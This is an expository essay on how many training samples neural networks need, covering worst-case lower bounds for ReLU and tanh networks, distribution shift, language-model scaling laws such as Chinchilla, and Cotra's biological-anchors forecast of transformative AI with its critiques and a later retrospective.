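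The best possible rate in the number of samples is at most 1/p + 1/d for any α. The table shows what this means for 20 inputs when there are enough samples that constant factors no longer matter.

| Error measure | Highest possible rate | Increase in samples needed to reduce the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (p = 1) | 1.05 | at least 9 times |
| Root-mean-square error (p = 2) | 0.55 | at least 66 times |
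| L⁴ error (p = 4) | 0.30 | at least 2,150 times |
| Largest error (p = ∞) | 0.05 | at least 10^20 times |

With α = 4, the naive count would predict an increase of only 1.8 times in every row.

The proof places a single spike at random. Cubes extending ¼·N^(−1/d) in every direction from each of the N samples fill at most half of the unit cube, so a spike of that width has at least an even chance of missing every sample. When it does, the samples are the same whether the spike points up or down, so the learner's average error over the two cases is at least the height of the spike.

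The two terms of the bound come from the spike's width and height. The spike occupies a share of the inputs proportional to 1/N, which contributes a factor of N^(−1/p) to its L^p size. The spike also has to get shorter as it gets narrower, because otherwise small networks could not approximate it well enough for it to belong to the class. But its height never has to shrink faster than N^(−1/d), up to a constant factor. Nobody knows whether 1/p + 1/d is the best possible bound or whether the true limit is closer to 1/p.

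The same argument covers operators, such as the groundwater operator. Their inputs are functions, which have infinitely many dimensions, so the 1/d term disappears. For the classes of operators that Grohs and colleagues studied, the rate is at most 1/p, and the largest error over a suitable set of inputs does not fall as any power of N.

### Fifteen inputs and seven layers

Rates describe only what happens as the sample grows. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, calculated actual numbers of samples for networks of a fixed shape. If a ReLU network has d inputs, L layers of width up to 3d, and no coefficient larger than c in size, a learner that guarantees a uniform error of 1/1024 needs at least

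2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

samples. With 15 inputs, 7 layers and c = 2, this is about 10^160, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The largest network of this shape has only 11,116 parameters. An eighth layer would add 2,070 parameters and multiply the number of samples by about 10^29.

The learner may choose each input after seeing the labels of the earlier ones, and may also make random choices. This does not help much, because until the learner happens to pick an input inside the spike, every label is 0 and gives no information about where to look next.

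The figure of 10^160 is less alarming given the scale of the outputs. If every coefficient is 2, the network's output can reach about 17 trillion, so requiring an error of at most 1/1024 is extremely strict. For an error of 10 million, which is less than a millionth of that output, the general formula gives a lower bound of about 9 billion samples. For an error of 100 million, it gives no useful lower bound. The number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of inputs and layers, but for a coarser accuracy the growth may start only with larger networks.

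Berner and colleagues also trained a network on 1,000 random samples of the function log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x). The network's mean absolute error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, about 68 times as large.

They then ran 8,640 experiments in which student networks trained on 100 to 100,000 samples labeled by teacher networks with random weights and one or three inputs. The largest error was clearly higher than the average error throughout, and with one input it seemed to stop shrinking as the sample grew. In one case with 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027 and the mean error was 0.00024, because the teacher had spikes that fell between the samples. Spikes therefore occur without anyone designing them, although these errors were small. The experiments do not show that typical targets need exponentially many samples.

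### Smooth activations

Spikes that are exactly 0 at every sample depend on the ReLU, which is constant for negative inputs. Networks of tanh units are analytic, so one that outputs 0 throughout a small region outputs 0 everywhere.

*Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) proves that for tanh networks with P parameters, almost any 2P + 1 exact samples determine the whole function. The proof again works by counting dimensions, this time for pairs of weight settings, which together contain 2P numbers. After 2P + 1 samples, any two weight settings that agree on all the samples compute the same function. For a tanh version of the 221-parameter network, 443 samples are enough, and they can all come from a small region.

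They also bound the uniform error when the samples are inexact, provided the weights lie in a closed and bounded set that excludes redundant units, such as two units in the same layer with identical incoming weights and thresholds. The error is then at most the sum of the label error and the fitting error, divided by a constant δ. The theorem shows that δ is positive, but δ may be so small that the bound is useless. Gradient descent provably finds the right weights if it starts close enough to them.

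Grohs and Trödler had shown earlier in 2026, in *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision*, how severe this instability can be. They stack tanh layers to build a bump that is almost 0 outside a small cube, and assume that the learner cannot distinguish values below some threshold from 0. With 15 inputs, 12 layers of width 45, coefficients up to 2 and a threshold of 10^(−69), every method that uses up to 10^71 samples has a uniform error of at least 0.49 on some target. No real measurement is precise to 69 decimal places, so the guarantee for exact samples has no practical value for this class of networks.

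### Knowing more about the target

All these lower bounds concern the worst target in the class of all networks of a given shape. For each learning method, at least one of those networks is hard to learn. Berner and colleagues leave open whether most of them are hard to learn.

Knowing more about the target can remove the problem. If the target is known to be a quadratic polynomial in 15 variables, the learner has to find only 136 coefficients, and 136 well-placed exact samples determine the function everywhere. Berner and colleagues note that a learner could fit a polynomial first and then write it as a network. Most of the network's weights would then be fixed in advance, which is very different from the usual way of training networks.

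Some knowledge helps less. Suppose the learner knows only that changing each input by at most t changes the output by at most t. With 15 inputs between 0 and 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 everywhere still takes at least 5^15 samples, or about 30 billion. Every point must lie within 0.1 of a sample in each coordinate, because the slope limit rules out steep spikes but still allows many shallow ones between samples.

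Krieg and Ullrich argue that the worst case is the right measure even when there is only one target to learn. Before seeing any data, the learner knows only which functions are possible, so the best guarantee it can have is the worst error over those functions. Someone who thinks a lower bound is too pessimistic for a particular problem therefore needs to say which of these functions can be ruled out, and why.

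### Inputs unlike the training data

When a model is used on inputs unlike its training data, its average error in training may no longer be relevant. Berner and colleagues list this problem, called distribution shift, among the cases that call for uniform accuracy, along with the numerical solution of equations in physics and security-critical systems such as face recognition. A uniform error of ε guarantees an average error of at most ε under any distribution of inputs, while a small average error under the training distribution doesn't guarantee a small one under others. If the network with a mean error of 0.0028 were used only near its worst input, its typical error would be close to 0.19.

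A parameter count still gives a guarantee if the shift between training and use is limited. If no group of inputs is more than K times as common in use as in training, an error rate of ε on the training distribution becomes at most Kε in use. For example, if K is 10 and the 221-weight network has to be right 90% of the time in use, its error rate on the training distribution has to be at most 1%, which raises the counting bound from about 12,300 examples to about 123,000.

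If some inputs never occur in training, K is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose a ReLU network has one input and all its training inputs lie between 0 and 0.5. Adding the term 2ρ(2x − 1) requires one more hidden unit and doesn't change the output on those inputs, but it raises the output at x = 1 by 2. The learner cannot determine from more examples in the same range whether the target includes this term. For tanh networks, exact samples from that range would determine the function everywhere, but tiny errors in the labels could lead to large errors outside the range.

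Labelled examples from the new distribution are more informative than a parameter count. Once a classifier is trained, 265 of them are enough to measure its error rate to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, however many parameters it has. No random test of practical size can measure its largest error over all inputs this way. If a classifier is wrong on one input in a million, a test of 100,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of finding no mistakes.

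## Predicting data needs from the size of a brain or a model

Nobody has constructed the target function for a language model, so people who plan or forecast large training runs have to find the number of parameters in other ways. They then use measured trends instead of theorems to estimate how much data those parameters need.

### Dividing a compute budget

To measure the trends, researchers train language models of many sizes on different amounts of text and fit a formula to the results. For N parameters and D training tokens, the usual formula for the loss on new text is

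L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms resemble Barron's approximation and estimation errors, but all five constants come from experiments.

Training takes about C = 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), since each parameter takes part in about six additions and multiplications per token. With a fixed budget C, a larger model therefore has to see fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and setting its derivative to zero gives

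α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.

If α and β are equal, D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), so the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same for every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that when α is about 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A. The ratio is sensitive to these constants, and increasing B by 10% raises it by 31%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, recommended training very large models on fairly little data and stopping well before the loss levels off. They found that, for compute C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, so with ten times the compute, the model should be 5.4 times larger and the data only 1.9 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found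 that both should grow at the same rate, or 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, which was trained with the same compute but had four times as many parameters and a quarter of the data.

Part of the disagreement arises because Kaplan and colleagues left the layers that convert between tokens and vectors out of their parameter counts. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) compares the two counts for a range of models. The smallest has 5.2 million parameters, or 0.33 million by Kaplan's method, and the largest has 902 million, or 826 million by Kaplan's method. The true size grows 174-fold over this range, while Kaplan's count grows 2,500-fold. By a rough calculation, that difference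 alone would turn a true exponent of 0.5 into about 0.6.

### Revisions and current practice

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that other researchers have also found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. One group found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality data. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that both exponents are 1/3. If so, the best ratio depends only on A and B, and the part of the loss above E falls as C^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much compute.

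*Skaling* (2026) instead finds that the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls as compute grows. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times the compute its data cover, it estimates a best ratio of 20 to 40, while the usual formula fitted to the same data gives about 380. With that budget, the model would have about 330 billion parameters at a ratio of 30 and 94 billion at a ratio of 380. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the estimated best model size depends on the form of the fitted law. Many experiments provide too little information to settle the matter. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) checked 24 published designs and found that 13 covered too narrow a range of ratios for reliable extrapolation.

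Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The research group Epoch AI lists 26 for Nemotron-4 340B and 96 for Qwen2-72B, both from 2024. Llama 3 8B had about 1,900, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a company that expects many users can save money overall by spending more to train a smaller one. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that models are consistently smaller and trained on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

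### Why 20 tokens per parameter is not a sample complexity

Training at the ratio of 20 takes the least compute to reach a given loss, but other combinations of model size and data reach the same loss. The table shows some of them for α = β = 0.35 and a best ratio of 20.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Relative training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1,900 | 5.2 |
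| 10 billion | 200 billion | 20 | 1 |
| 30 billion | 91 billion | 3 | 1.4 |
| 100 billion | 57 billion | 0.6 | 2.8 |

The model with 100 billion parameters needs the fewest tokens, although it would need the most if data needs simply rose with parameter count. According to the formula, no number of parameters would reduce the requirement below about 28 billion tokens.

The ratio of 20 depends on the cost of computation and, unlike a sample-complexity bound or the rule of thumb W/ε, is not tied to a particular error. If text were expensive and computation cheap, the best ratio would be lower. The fitted constants also describe one training method on one kind of text, so they do not show how much data a better learner would need.

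### From a brain to a number of samples

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) applied a similar formula to a model that nobody had built. Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to forecast when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model. Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report defines such a model as one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

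The main version of the estimate starts with the human brain, which Cotra took to perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. She assumed that an artificial model would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much information as a person processes in one second.

The next step converts computation into parameters. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input, and Cotra assumed that a model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. These ranges give 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. Cotra chose a central value of 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. The conversion depends on the architecture, since some networks use only a small fraction of their parameters for each input.

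A scaling law then gives the number of samples as K·P^α, where P is the number of parameters. With Cotra's central values, K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the model needs 6.5 × 10^14 samples, or about two per parameter.

The last quantity is the effective horizon length, H, which is roughly how much experience the learner needs to tell whether a change to the model was an improvement. For predicting text, one token may be enough. For running a company, it might take years. If F is the number of FLOP per subjective second, the total is

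training compute = F × H × K·P^α.

Cotra considered horizons from one second to about 32 years and divided them into three groups.

| Horizon | Central length | FLOP from the central values | Median FLOP in the report | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 | 20% |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 | 15% |

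The report's medians come from combining wide probability distributions, so they differ from the result of multiplying the central values.

### How the estimate moves

Raising α from 0.8 to 1 while keeping K at 1,700 multiplies the number of samples by nearly 800. But K and α come from the same measurements, so a new α also requires a new K. Choosing K to keep the number of samples unchanged for a network the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, reduces the increase to 4.4-fold. Chinchilla's ratio, with each token counted as a sample, gives 6 × 10^15 samples, about nine times Cotra's figure.

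The horizon matters much more, because lengthening it from one second to 32 years multiplies the compute by a billion. Cotra called it the biggest source of uncertainty. The argument for a long horizon is that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training might need feedback over similar periods.

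A short horizon might also be enough, for several reasons. People can reward actions that they expect to have good results later, or train a model on short reasoning steps that it then combines. Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones, and long-term skills may be simple enough to learn from few examples.

Cotra also worked out an example with mixed horizons. Suppose 80% of the samples last one second, 80% of the rest last ten seconds, and so on, until all the remaining samples last a billion seconds. The average sample then lasts 15 minutes. If the share at each step is 20% instead of 80%, the average is 4.4 years. Nobody had measured this share for a transformative task, and the parameter count gives no information about it.

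To convert the compute estimate into a date, Cotra forecast hardware prices, spending and improvements in algorithms. The final distribution also included other biological comparisons, such as the roughly 10^41 FLOP of computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history. Epoch AI reports the result as an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable before 2030 and a 50% chance by 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

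### Does a brain's size limit an artificial design?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the comparison with the brain altogether. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy very differently, and Yudkowsky argued that they also use computation too differently for one to predict the other. The first successful design might not even be a single large neural network, and then estimates of its parameters and samples would be meaningless.

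One reply is that the estimate can serve as a rough upper bound. As Epoch AI explains, training one huge model is an unusually brute-force approach. If it would work with a certain amount of compute, someone should be able to build transformative AI by the time that much compute is affordable, either this way or more cheaply. This does not require the cheapest design to resemble a brain. But an upper bound does not give the most likely date, and Cotra used the median of the distribution as a central estimate.

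Yudkowsky answered that the bound holds only if the brute-force approach works at all. He expected a GPT model scaled up to brain size to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the forecast, finds that the scaling laws have mostly held since then and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. This is evidence against an early plateau, but it is not a clean test of the original design, because developers have also changed how they train models and now let them use more computation when answering.

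### The genome and a human lifetime

The human genome contains about 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits, of information. At 8 bits each, 3 × 10^14 parameters contain 400,000 times as much. If the genome describes a brain that can learn almost anything, perhaps training has to find only a few hundred million numbers. In a counting bound, the number of examples needed would then fall by the same factor of 400,000.

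Cotra included a version of this idea with 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of the genome, and a horizon of 1 to 32 years. Its median estimate was 3 × 10^33 FLOP, about 30,000 times less than for the ordinary long-horizon network. But she gave it a probability of only 10%, because nobody knew how to design a network in which so few parameters control so much computation. There was also no evidence that gradient descent could find the right values. Parity functions show the same gap between what a network can represent and what training can find.

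Cotra also used mice to test the idea. Mice have about as much DNA as people, so by this count a model somewhat smaller than a mouse brain should need no more than 7.5 × 10^8 parameters. Training it to learn new video games as quickly as a person would then have cost a few million dollars in 2020, compared with about $200 million under the ordinary estimate. Researchers had tried to build models that learn new skills quickly and had limited success, and Cotra took this as evidence against the lower estimate.

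Another objection is that people learn from far less data than the scaling law predicts. A 32-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds and has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If each synapse is a parameter, the brain has at least 100,000 parameters for every second of experience. Cotra's formula predicts that a network of similar size would need 6.5 × 10^14 samples, which at one sample per second would take 650,000 lifetimes of 32 years.

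Language models are also trained on far more text than any person reads. Reading three words per second for 32 years without a break would cover about 3 billion words. At three quarters of a word per token, GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens contain about 75 times as many words, and Llama 3 8B's 15 trillion contain nearly 4,000 times as many. In games, professional players typically train for a few years, whereas Cotra reports that OpenAI's Dota system played for the equivalent of 7,000 years and DeepMind's StarCraft system for 400,000.

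Cotra replies that babies may start with useful expectations about faces, objects and language, which evolution took a very long time to produce. A training run would first have to find a similarly efficient learner, which could take enormous amounts of data. The genome's 750 megabytes limit how much evolution can have supplied, but they are enough for a good learning method. Human learning therefore proves that some learner can manage with little data, but not that gradient descent can do so from random weights. Cotra gave only a 5% probability to the hypothesis that training needs about as much compute as a human lifetime.

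### The forecast's record

Cotra's forecast now looks too slow, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than she expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the forecast with Epoch AI's data on effective compute, the compute available for a training run multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Cotra expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Algorithms alone became about 3 times as efficient each year, instead of the 1.3 times she expected. She had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on one study of image classifiers, and wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other.

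After six years, the two growth rates give totals that differ by a factor of nearly 700. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Growth of 10.7 times a year from 2020 brings this to about 5 × 10^29 effective FLOP in 2026, a twentieth of the short-horizon median. Faster growth also makes the date depend less on the horizon. The medians for short and long horizons differ by a factor of 10 million, which takes almost 13 years to cover at the forecast rate and 7 at the measured one.

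According to the retrospective, Cotra had moved the median date to 2040 by 2022, and John Crox got 2030 when he put the measured growth rates into an extended version of the model. The 2030 date assumes that the rapid growth continues.

By late 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The retrospective argues that a horizon of seconds is too short for human-level AI because models can already handle tasks lasting hours. This confuses the length of a training sample with the length of a task the trained model can do. If a model trained on short samples can do day-long tasks, that is evidence for a short horizon.

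Epoch AI's November 2026 report *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Such tests measure what models can do, so they do not check Cotra's figure of 6.5 × 10^14 samples. Checking it would require training a model of the size she described and measuring how much data it needed.
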